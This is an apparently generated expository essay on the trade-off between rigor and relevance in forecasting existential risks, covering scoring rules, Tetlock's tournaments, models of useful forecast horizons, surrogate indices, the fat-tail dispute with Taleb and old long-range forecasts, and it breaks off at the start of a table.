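# Long-run existential-risk questions and short-run forecasting questions: the trade-off between rigor and relevance

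## Why important questions resolve slowly and fast questions may not matter

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, began running tournaments in the 1980s to find out how well political experts predict, and the US intelligence community later funded much larger ones. Existential risks are threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war between great powers, or advanced AI that escapes human control. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing them would like forecasts from people with a track record, and tournaments are the best-tested way to build one.

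Forecasting tournaments rely on questions that resolve (reach a clear, checkable answer) within months or a few years, while the central questions about existential risk may stay open until the end of the century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat this mismatch as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A question is rigorous to the extent that a clear, observable outcome can settle how good a forecast was, and relevant to the extent that its answer bears on the long-run outcome or decision people care about.

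### How a tournament scores a forecast

Every tournament starts with a question whose answer will leave little room for dispute. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives a typical example, which asked whether Italy's Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a confidence vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. Forecasters entered a probability between 0% and 100% and could revise it as often as they liked until the question closed. The organisers then resolved the question by checking what had happened. The time between a forecast and this resolution is called the forecast's horizon. Forecasters were ranked by their average score across days and questions.

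The precise wording of forecasting questions keeps people from explaining away failed predictions. As Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance depending on context, and a pundit whose prediction fails can always say that the event nearly happened or is still coming. Stating a probability and a deadline rules out both excuses.

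The usual score for forecasts is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over the possible answers. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 each time. For yes-or-no questions, the formula simplifies to 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer.

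The logarithmic score is ln(f), the natural logarithm of the same number. Its best value is 0, and it has no lower limit. The 90% forecaster gets −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is p and reports q expects a score of 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which rearranges to 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is a penalty for misreporting that is zero only when q equals p.

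The rules part company at the extremes:

| Forecast for an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.020 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.500 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 1.620 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 1.960 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 1.996 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 2.000 | −∞ |

If an unlikely event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance only slightly more than one who gave it one in a hundred. The logarithmic score separates the two much more, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called the event impossible. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer the logarithmic score for existential risk. Some scholars would instead use an improper rule that penalizes underestimating the risk of a catastrophe more than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues reject this because skewing the forecasts would damage researchers' credibility. They agree that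 policy-makers may reasonably treat the two errors differently, but only after forecasters have given their honest estimates.

### What the intelligence tournaments established

Much of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university-based groups competed at first, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead, won. Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2014 that its best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the plain average of a control group by 60%. Probability training, teamwork and statistical weighting all helped. The project also moved the top 2% of each year's forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". Their results did not fall back toward the average the following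 year, which is good evidence that they owed more to skill than to luck. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, the project's average Brier scores ran 25% to 70% below those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

IARPA chose short-run questions because it wanted to improve analysts' probability judgments, which required quick feedback on accuracy. To separate good forecasters from bad ones, its question writers picked events they judged to have between a 10% and 90% chance of happening. In the two years that Mellers and colleagues studied, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock told Nathan Labenz that the longest IARPA forecasts ran 18 to 24 months and that most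 ran 12 months or less.

Even within that window, forecasts were less accurate the further they were from resolution. On second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last. Untrained people working alone went from 0.46 to 0.26, and their first-week score was close to what someone would get by answering 50% to every question.

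### The trade-off and the charge of triviality

Karger and colleagues list this trade-off first among ten challenges for existential-risk tournaments. They write that rigor is not enough, because a rigorous answer to the questions that matter most for policy may take decades, and "by then we may have dallied too long." They propose a portfolio of questions whose weaknesses offset one another. Some would resolve clearly but have doubtful relevance, such as whether a naval clash will kill anyone in the South China Sea this year. Others would be plainly relevant but hard or impossible to resolve, such as how much a given policy would reduce the risk, which is the question a minister would most like answered. Waiting can't settle that question, because the answer depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different policy.

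The idea predates 2022. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) told an audience of scientists and technologists that there was a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policy-makers cared about the stability of the eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions, but these could not be used as tournament questions as they stood. Forecasters could be asked about Spanish bond yields instead, but Tetlock said these revealed "not very much" about whether the eurozone would survive. He compared this criticism of tournaments to the old joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists the same weakness, along with cost, among the obstacles to using tournament methods in practical decisions.

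A harsher version of the complaint is that the early tournaments were games of trivial pursuits. Karger and colleagues trace this complaint to the difficulty of reconciling rigor with relevance, and cite the new edition of *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock 2017) for a partial rebuttal. They cite the same edition for the idea that informed observers can nominate several early correlates of a long-run risk, so that a number of small questions together bear on a large one, and for the condition that forecasts of early events help only if those events really are precursors of the catastrophe and suggest something to do about it. Given that condition, the rebuttal can hardly be more than partial. It answers the claim that small questions are trivial by nature, but leaves open whether any particular set of them is worth asking.

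The argument resumed in 2022, when Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, and his co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that tried to assess extreme risks through sports-like contests. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the programme had never had that aim. They granted that predicting small naval clashes looks trivial beside a war between the United States and China that could kill 600 million people. But they argued that dismissing the work for that reason is like dismissing vision scientists who improve human eyesight by 30% because people still can't spot predators miles away. Better short-run forecasts are useful in themselves. In their rough illustration, an official who wants to catch half of all real threats must accept false alarms in 31% of harmless cases with ordinary forecasters, but in only 16% with superforecasters. They also asked what a prudent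 US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%.

This is a fair defence of short-run accuracy, but it is less useful to anyone hoping to learn about extinction. The eyesight analogy illustrates this limit, since the predators are still far away. Tetlock and colleagues themselves see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink toward zero as events get rarer, and they note that nobody had yet tested how well superforecasters handle extreme risks.

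### Why long-run risk questions resist scoring

Whether humanity will go extinct by 2100 is among the most relevant questions a forecaster can be asked, and its wording is no vaguer than that of many tournament questions. The difficulty comes after the forecaster answers, when someone should resolve the question, score the forecast and give the forecaster feedback to learn from.

The most obvious problem is delay. When a forecast made in 2022 resolves in 2100, most of the people who made it will be dead, and the decisions it might have informed will have been made long before.

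People forecasting events in 2100 also get no rapid feedback, which Karger and colleagues treat as a prerequisite for learning. The lack of feedback may even make their forecasts worse. In Tetlock's early studies of political experts, accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", people devoted to one big theory, when they made five-year forecasts within their own specialty. Tetlock attributed this to distant feedback, which he said weakens accountability and emboldens hedgehogs to rely on theory instead of data.

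Forecasts of existential risk are also hard to judge because the twenty-first century happens only once. IARPA's forecasters answered many questions, so good luck on one tended to cancel bad luck on another. If the century passes without a catastrophe, the danger may have been small all along, or humanity may have been lucky, and the historical record would look the same either way. Tetlock and colleagues, describing their critics' case, say that it may take centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated (whose 10% events happen about 10% of the time), and that even this evidence would come from "a quirky single run of history." They reply that declining to forecast doesn't avoid the problem, because people who call one risk more compelling than another are still making an implicit probability judgment.

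Small probabilities are also harder to test and to judge. IARPA avoided questions about events its question writers thought less than 10% likely, and many estimates of existential risk are far below that. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters and another gives each of them 0.1%. If none of the 100 happens, the evidence favours the lower forecaster by a factor of 0.999¹⁰⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5, which is weak evidence from 100 questions. Karger and colleagues also draw on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and tend to ignore them otherwise.

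Now put the single outcome and the small probabilities together. One forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance. Another gives it 3%. (These were the median forecasts of superforecasters and of AI experts for extinction caused by AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which researchers of the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.) The two disagree by a factor of almost eight, quite enough to change how much a government should spend on prevention. Suppose that 2100 arrives and humanity is still here. The first forecaster had given that outcome 99.62% and the second had given it 97%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster over another, is

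0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03.

An observer who began 78 years ago by giving each forecaster a 50% chance of being right would now give the first forecaster a 50.7% chance.

Scoring the forecasts doesn't help, because the scores contain the same information as the likelihood ratio. The Brier scores are 0.00003 and 0.0018. Two forecasters who say 60% and 70% about an ordinary event that then happens end up 0.14 apart on the Brier scale, nearly eighty times the gap here. The logarithmic scores are −0.004 and −0.030, and the gap between them, 0.027, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio would reach 20 only if humanity survived about 112 such periods in a row, with the same pair of forecasts for each, which would take close to nine thousand years.

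Extinction would distinguish the two forecasters much better, with a ratio of 0.03/0.0038, or about 7.9, in favour of the second, but nobody would be alive to make the comparison.

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and this removes the incentive to forecast honestly. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty because the forecaster expects a score whichever way the event turns out. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who is scored only if humanity survives receives a penalty of 2q², where q is the reported chance of extinction. Reporting zero minimises that penalty, whatever the forecaster believes. Zero is also the best report under the logarithmic score. A tournament that paid out in 2100 on the actual outcome would therefore favour people who called extinction impossible.

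Prizes can't fix the scheme, because they lose their value over such a long wait. At 5% interest, 100 dollars payable in 78 years is worth 100/1.05⁷⁸ today, or about 2.20 dollars. Suppose the prize falls linearly from 100 dollars for a Brier score of 0 to nothing for a score of 2, and that a referee survives in every case. A forecaster who believes the probability is 3% but reports 0.38% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0014. That loses them about seven cents in 2100, which is worth less than a fifth of a cent today. Status would work no better. IARPA's forecasters received flat payments and competed for places on a leaderboard, but a leaderboard that appears in 2100 would give people working now little incentive.

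### How a fast question can be rigorous and useless

Shortening the horizon eases most of these problems. Answers arrive while people can still learn from them, and organisers can ask enough questions to tell skill from luck. But the questions may lose their connection to the long-run risk.

Karger and colleagues offer a deliberately silly example: whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series. The question is as rigorous as anyone could wish, and as a guide to whether AI will cause a catastrophe it is worthless. The reason fits in one line of probability. Let X be the long-run catastrophe and A the short-run event. Then

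p(X) = p(A) × p(X | A) + p(not A) × p(X | not A),

where p(X | A) is the chance of the catastrophe given that A happens. If X is equally likely with and without A, then learning whether A happened leaves the estimate of X exactly where it was. A forecaster could call every World Series correctly for thirty years and be no better a guide to AI.

Fast questions that sound relevant to a larger issue are harder to judge than obviously irrelevant ones, such as questions about baseball. In 2015, Tetlock told an audience about a set of questions on whether China would become more aggressive, covering naval incidents, fishing rights and defence spending, among other things. Margaret Levi, an audience member, objected that a country might take any of these steps for short-term reasons, so the separate events need not add up to aggression on anything big. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that the answers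 would tip the debate a little one way or the other. The value of such questions depends on how much their answers shift the debate, and a plausible-sounding link does not settle that.

A short-run question is of little use if its outcome is almost certain, even when it is strongly linked to the long-run question. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would drastically raise estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction. But Karger and colleagues give it an illustrative probability of less than one in 100,000, so a question about it would almost certainly resolve "no" and forecasters would learn almost nothing from it. Naval skirmishes that kill a few people are much more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but barely change the long-run estimate when they occur. The trade-off between rigor and relevance therefore also appears, on a smaller scale, among short-run questions, because the events that would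 change long-run estimates most are mostly unlikely to happen soon.

Tournament scores measure how accurate forecasts are, not how much the questions matter, so accurate forecasts on an unimportant question look just as impressive on a leaderboard as those on a vital one. Karger and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to check whether the observers who nominate early warning signs choose well.

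They still propose several ways to connect short-run forecasting questions to long-run existential-risk questions. Some use objective metrics, which compare a forecast with what happened, and others use intersubjective metrics, which compare it with other people's judgments.

- A question cluster gathers short-run indicators, events or measurements that resolve within a few years, which correlate with the same long-run outcome but little with each other.
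- A conditional tree splits the probability of a long-run outcome according to whether chosen earlier events occur.
- Reciprocal scoring rewards skilled forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled team, so that even a forecast about 2100 can receive a score within days.
- A hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament rewards teams for explanations that move other forecasters toward more accurate probabilities.
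- A risk-mitigation tournament asks teams to predict each other's estimates of how far a policy would reduce a risk if it took effect immediately.
- Practice in simulated worlds gives forecasters experience with tiny probabilities and runaway feedback before they turn to real risks.
- Rolling short-run forecasts let policy-makers adjust their decisions every few years as new evidence arrives, without staking everything on one forecast of the distant future.

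## Models of how far ahead forecasting is useful

Karger and colleagues consider how their project might fail. In their scenario, a tournament collects forecasts every year from 2022 for outcomes up to 2072, but by 2025 it is clear that accuracy falls quickly as the time horizon grows and that people keep making large revisions to their forecasts for 2030. There would then be little reason to trust forecasts for 2050. Karger and colleagues would continue the project anyway, because they think forecasts only a few years ahead can still guide policy on long-run risks. They support this view with a small model of their own and two lines of work from economics.

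### Accuracy multiplied by warning time

A longer horizon makes forecasts less accurate but gives governments more time to act on them. Karger and colleagues multiply the two effects:

policy utility = accuracy × rapidity of delivery.

"Rapidity" means warning time, or how much chance a society has to adopt a sensible policy before the event. The name is confusing because the quantity grows with the horizon. Accuracy is how much a forecast improves on the proper score of someone who knows nothing about the question. Both are supposed to run from 0 to 1, and a perfect forecast that comes too late is worth nothing, as is an early forecast with no skill.

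For a forecast t years ahead, the formulas are

accuracy = short-term accuracy × d^√t

rapidity = log(√(1 + t)) + 0.1,

where d is a number below 1 that sets how fast accuracy decays. The square root makes accuracy fall steeply over the first few years and more gently later. Rapidity also changes most in the early years. Karger and colleagues doubt that 100 years' notice of an asteroid strike would lead to a much better response than 50 years' notice.

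They don't give the base of the logarithm. Base 10 keeps rapidity below 1 over the 50 years they consider, whereas the natural logarithm would take it past 1 after about five. With base 10, a starting accuracy of 1 and d = 0.75, a forecast six years ahead has an accuracy of 0.49 and a rapidity of 0.52, which gives a utility of 0.26. Other horizons work out as follows:

| Years ahead | Rapidity | Utility if d = 0.75 | Utility if d = 0.9 |
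|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Karger and colleagues use 0.75 for conventionally scored forecasts and 0.9 for reciprocal scoring, which they expect to slow the decay. Utility peaks about six years ahead in the first case and about 24 years ahead in the second. Using the natural logarithm would move the peaks only to about 7 and 27 years. These peaks fit the ranges they name as most useful, 5 to 10 years and 20 to 40 years. But the second curve is so flat that its peak means little. A ten-year forecast has 93% of the maximum utility, and a 50-year forecast has 95%.

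Karger and colleagues call these curves their best guesses, and the guess about d matters most. If d were 0.95, the peak would move to about 67 years, beyond the span they had in mind. The constant 0.1 causes a smaller problem. They say that accurately predicting a solar storm that will vaporize everyone tomorrow would be useless, but their formula gives that prediction a utility of about 0.1, more than a third of the maximum under fast decay.

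Karger and colleagues also leave relevance out of the model to keep the formula simple. A six-year forecast of a baseball result therefore has the same utility as an equally accurate six-year forecast of an engineered pandemic. They suspect that good questions get harder to write as the horizon lengthens, which would strengthen the case for short-run questions. But if relevance rises with the horizon, as the rigor-relevance trade-off suggests, then including it would make utility peak at a longer horizon.

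Based on the model, they advise relying mainly on one-to-three-year forecasts on well-chosen questions, with some weight on forecasts four to ten years out. They suggest treating humanity's survival as a series of five-to-ten-year problems instead of one problem spanning the century.

### Replacing long-run forecasts with repeated short-run ones

In *Prediction*, a working paper that an economics journal published in 2021, Millner and Heyen (2018) make a more developed argument for short horizons. They argue that planners can usually change course, and that short-run forecasts will eventually cover events that are now far off. They therefore object to the assumption, which people often make, that a very uncertain long run calls for better long-run forecasts.

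In the model, a decision-maker controls some quantity, such as a tax rate or the height of a flood barrier, and can change it in every period. Each period has its own ideal setting, and the decision-maker loses half the squared gap between the actual and ideal settings. Changing the setting costs ½c times the square of the change, so abrupt changes cost far more than gradual ones. Raising a barrier by ten metres at once costs 50c, while raising it in ten steps of one metre costs 5c. This assumption favours long-run forecasts, because early warning makes gradual adjustment possible.

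Every period also brings new forecasts for all future periods. The best policy is a weighted average of the current setting and the settings that the decision-maker expects to be ideal now and in each future period. The weights on these expected ideal settings shrink by a constant factor with each period ahead. If c = 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and a loss next period counts 95% as much as the same loss now, the current setting gets about 58% of the weight. All periods ten or more steps ahead together get about 0.1%.

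Millner and Heyen gave such a decision-maker an imaginary budget of forecast precision to divide among horizons. Most of it went to forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little to anything beyond ten, even when adjustment was very costly. The long run often comes out ahead when each horizon is valued in isolation, since uncertainty is greatest there and early warnings save the most money. It loses that lead when forecasts can replace one another. Someone with a poor five-year forecast will get a four-year forecast of the same event next year and a three-year forecast the year after, and can correct the plan each time.

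A period in the model is the time between forecast updates, perhaps a day for weather and a quarter for inflation. So the result doesn't mean that forecasts stop being useful after four years, or any other number of years.

How far ahead forecasting is useful depends on being able to adjust. Farmers who choose a crop at the start of the season can't switch a couple of months later, as the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) explains, so they need a reliable forecast for the whole season before planting. Raising c doesn't reproduce their situation, because as c grows without limit, the best policy in the model is to leave the setting alone, and forecasts of every length become useless. Farmers can choose freely, but only once, so they need long-run forecasts.

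Irreversible harm is a separate difficulty. A decision-maker in the model who builds the barrier too low suffers the damage for one period and can raise it in the next, but nobody can correct a mistake after extinction. The model also leaves out remedies that can't be rushed. If a defence against engineered pathogens takes ten years to build and forecasters can see an attack coming only three years ahead, updating the forecast every year won't get the defence built in time. The decision-maker in the model can always build faster, although raising the barrier ten metres in three steps instead of ten would cost a little over three times as much.

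Millner and Heyen note that their model assumes symmetric losses and a decision-maker who can't influence the environment. They think it suits a town adapting to climate change, but not the world's efforts to limit it. Preventing an existential catastrophe looks more like the second case. Karger and colleagues cite the result on the condition that policy-makers remain able to adjust, which may well not hold for existential risks.

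### Estimating long-run effects from short-run proxies

Karger and colleagues also draw on the surrogate index, a statistical method that estimates a policy's long-run effect from measurements taken soon after the policy begins (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, *The Surrogate Index*, 2019).

The method combines two data sets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received a treatment and how people were doing a short time later, but the long-run outcome won't be known for years. The second consists of older records that include the same short-run measures and the long-run outcome, but not the treatment. Researchers use the older records to fit a formula that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run measures. They then apply the formula to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for treated and untreated people.

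Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3. In older records, each extra maths point is associated with a 0.4-percentage-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra reading point with a 0.6-percentage-point higher chance. The estimated effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 percentage points, and researchers can calculate it years before the pupils reach graduation age.

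In the final version of the paper, Athey and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. They set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and tried to recover them using records from three other sites. With six quarters of short-run data, their estimate came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, and its standard errors were 35% smaller. (Karger and colleagues mistakenly say the method was applied to childhood interventions.)

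The estimate is valid under three assumptions. First, assignment to the treatment must be as good as random once researchers account for people's earlier characteristics. Second, "surrogacy" requires the treatment's whole effect on the long-run outcome to pass through the short-run measures. This would fail if, for example, smaller classes also improved social skills that test scores don't measure, and the index would then leave out part of the benefit. Third, "comparability" requires the short-run measures to predict the long-run outcome in the same way in both data sets. Researchers can't check surrogacy with these data alone, because neither set contains the treatment, the short-run measures and the long-run outcome together.

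A proxy can even move in the opposite direction from the outcome it stands for. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment increases people's short-term engagement but makes them less likely to stay in the long run. Similarly, a safety rule that punishes laboratories for accidents might reduce the number they report while the real number rises.

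*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that a surrogate index which matches long-run results in one experiment may not match them in another. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-run results across several studies.

That library could never include an entry for human extinction. The older records must include cases with different long-run outcomes, and humanity has survived every year on record. A formula fitted to those records would predict survival regardless of the short-run indicators, so its estimate of any policy's effect on extinction would be zero.

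Researchers could use smaller disasters instead, but they would have to assume that the indicators that precede thousands of deaths are related to billions of deaths in the same way. Extrapolating from small AI harms to large ones requires the same kind of assumption. Surrogacy and comparability both require the relationship between short-run and long-run outcomes to stay the same in new settings, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes, and a technology without precedent is an extreme case of a new setting.

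A question cluster is in effect a surrogate index that uses expert judgment instead of a fitted formula. It relies on much the same assumptions, but there are no past catastrophes to test them against.

### The dispute over fat tails

Taleb's attack on superforecasting rests on the mathematical difference between the probability of an event and the gain or loss it brings. Yes-or-no questions leave out the gain or loss, as Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. A trader can believe that the market will probably rise and still sensibly bet on a fall. If there is a 70% chance of a rise of 1 and a 30% chance of a fall of 10, the expected change is −2.3. Someone who forecasts a rise will be right most of the time but will lose money on average by betting on it.

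How much this matters depends on how likely extreme losses are. If losses follow a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, those that exceed a high threshold K usually exceed it only slightly. Multiplying K by the probability of passing it then gives a good estimate of the expected loss from such events. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls only as a power of the threshold:

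P(loss > K) = (L/K)^α,

where L sets the scale and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The true expected loss is then α/(α − 1) times the simple estimate. The multiplier is 1.5 when α is 3 and 11 when α is 1.1, and the expected loss is infinite when α is 1 or less. Because the multiplier is the same at every high threshold, Taleb argues that there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster" for a forecaster to predict.

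In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) call superforecasting a masquerade. They cite an estimate that puts the tail exponent α for pandemic deaths below 1, and conclude that nobody can usefully forecast the average death toll. They also conclude that Brier scores suit yes-or-no events but not the losses that follow. They would rather study the tail with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a distribution, and act early. Where survival is at stake, they think society should require evidence that something is harmless rather than wait for evidence of harm.

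The problem remains even when the distribution is capped at about eight billion deaths, the number of people alive. Suppose two analysts agree on the chance that a pandemic will kill more than a million people, but one thinks α is 0.8 and the other thinks it is 0.5. If a pandemic does pass a million deaths, the first expects a toll of about 26 million and the second about 178 million. The chance that it goes on to kill everyone is about 1 in 1,300 for the first analyst and 1 in 90 for the second. They would get identical scores on a tournament question about the million-death threshold.

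In their 2022 reply, Tetlock and colleagues accept that measuring tail risk requires other tools. Forecasters would have to give whole probability distributions, and researchers would score them with something like the logarithmic rule. But they object to replacing probability with precaution. Taleb and his co-authors admit that some claims of risk are frivolous, and Tetlock and colleagues reply that identifying the frivolous ones also requires an implicit probability judgment. Without such judgments, they argue, anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They regard the two research programmes as complementary.

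Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, deny this. They point out that a change in the shape of a distribution can make a loss less likely to pass a threshold and still raise the expected loss beyond it, so skill at forecasting whether a loss will pass the threshold is no evidence of skill at forecasting how large it will be. They also ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

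Their mathematics is a serious objection to using yes-or-no forecasts for pandemics and wars, but a weaker one to using them for extinction. By Taleb's reasoning, the simple estimate is exact if every event past the threshold does the same amount of harm. Extinction nearly meets that condition because the death toll cannot exceed the whole population.

The objection is more serious for short-run indicators, many of which are thresholds on fat-tailed quantities, such as the number of people who die in a naval clash or a disease outbreak. Asking about several thresholds helps. If forecasters give a 10% chance to an outbreak that kills more than a million people and 2% to one that kills more than ten million, their answers imply an α of about 0.7. But to estimate the chance of extinction from these answers, researchers would have to assume that the same curve still applies at a death toll 800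 times larger. They could ask about the higher thresholds directly, but the answers would be tiny probabilities that a tournament can hardly test.

### How long the benefits of prevention last

Tarsney (2023) considers far longer horizons in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Longtermists hold that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. A natural objection is that these effects are so hard to predict that people should decide based on near-term effects instead.

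To test the objection, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper sets out. Public health programmes in the developing world would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by a minute amount, p, which Tarsney deliberately sets low, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the research does prevent a catastrophe, the benefit lasts until some later event cancels it. Another disaster might destroy civilization anyway, for example. If such events arrive at a constant rate of r a year, the benefit has a probability of e^(−rt) of lasting t years, and the expected value of the research is

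p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where v(t) is the value of civilization in year t.

The answer depends on r and on how much civilization grows. If humanity eventually spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the research does more good than the health programmes as long as r is below about 0.000135. At that rate, the benefit has an even chance of lasting about 5,100 years. If civilization instead stays on Earth and provides ten billion years of healthy life annually, then with the same p the research is better only if r is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, which means an even chance of lasting about 35 million years. The most pessimistic academic estimate of near-term risk that Tarsney found was a 50% chance that humanity would not survive the century. If that level of danger persisted, r would be about 0.007.

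Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who maximize expected value and are willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, though, the case depends heavily on those probabilities, and people who are unwilling to base their choices on them may reject it. Karger and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper as treating the decline in forecasting accuracy as "an existential threat to longtermism", which is stronger than Tarsney's eventual conclusion.

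The decay in Tarsney's formula also differs from theirs, because Tarsney's r describes how long a benefit lasts, while d describes how well people foresee events. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe in 2040 needs a good forecast for 2040 but not for the year 5000, even if the value of success depends on what happens by then. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. The available evidence covers much shorter horizons, and Tarsney reads Tetlock's early data as showing that experts' accuracy declined toward chance but stayed significantly above it.

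## What old long-range forecasts show

The oldest systematic records of political forecasts come from Tetlock's research in the 1980s and 1990s. They give some idea of how fast accuracy declines, which Karger and colleagues had to guess for their model. But most of the records cover only a few years, and the small part that covers 25 years mainly concerns two subjects.

### Expert Political Judgment

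Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts for the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In 2014, Tetlock and colleagues put the total at about 29,000 predictions. The experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, according to the online magazine Cato Unbound.

Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reports in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that each participant in Tetlock's project made expert forecasts for two countries inside their specialty and non-expert forecasts for two outside it. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and Tetlock used this as a minimum standard for the experts.

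The questions covered outcomes 1 to 25 years ahead, but when the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had resolved. Its comparison of short-term and long-term accuracy is therefore mostly between forecasts of one or two years and forecasts of three to five.

The experts' accuracy fell only a little between short-term and long-term questions. On short-term questions, their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average, and their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes. On long-term questions, the gap was about 16 points and the share about 13%. Accuracy had little room to fall because the forecasts already explained so little at one or two years. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out," which is true, but Muehlhauser had expected a larger drop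 after hearing the claim.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the book, Collins reports that experts also did worse than formulas that extend the recent past into the future, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models.

Tetlock's book had almost no results beyond five years, so it could not settle whether accurate long-term political forecasting is possible. Readers have often drawn a stronger conclusion than the data allow. In an introduction to Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, for example, Daniel Kahneman wrote that the book had shown such forecasting to be more or less impossible. The book was also a poor test of how well experts can forecast when they try their hardest. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, there was no public contest, and Tetlock had to promise participants anonymity to recruit them.

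### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The last of the 25-year forecasts resolved in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts about nuclear proliferation and national borders in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Sudan or a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine. Fifteen participants counted as experts on proliferation and nine as experts on borders, based on their own accounts of their careers and publications. The others were well-educated generalists.

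Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters what they call a "sporting chance." They wanted questions between the unreasonably hard, such as who will be US president in 25 years, and the obvious, such as whether Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb. So they looked for variables that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years and whose changes have known causes.

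The table gives Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 1, half the range of the scale described earlier. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The base-rate column gives the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance what share of the changes would happen and gave each one that probability.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Always "no change" | Base rate | Generalists | Experts |
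|---|---|---|---|---|---|
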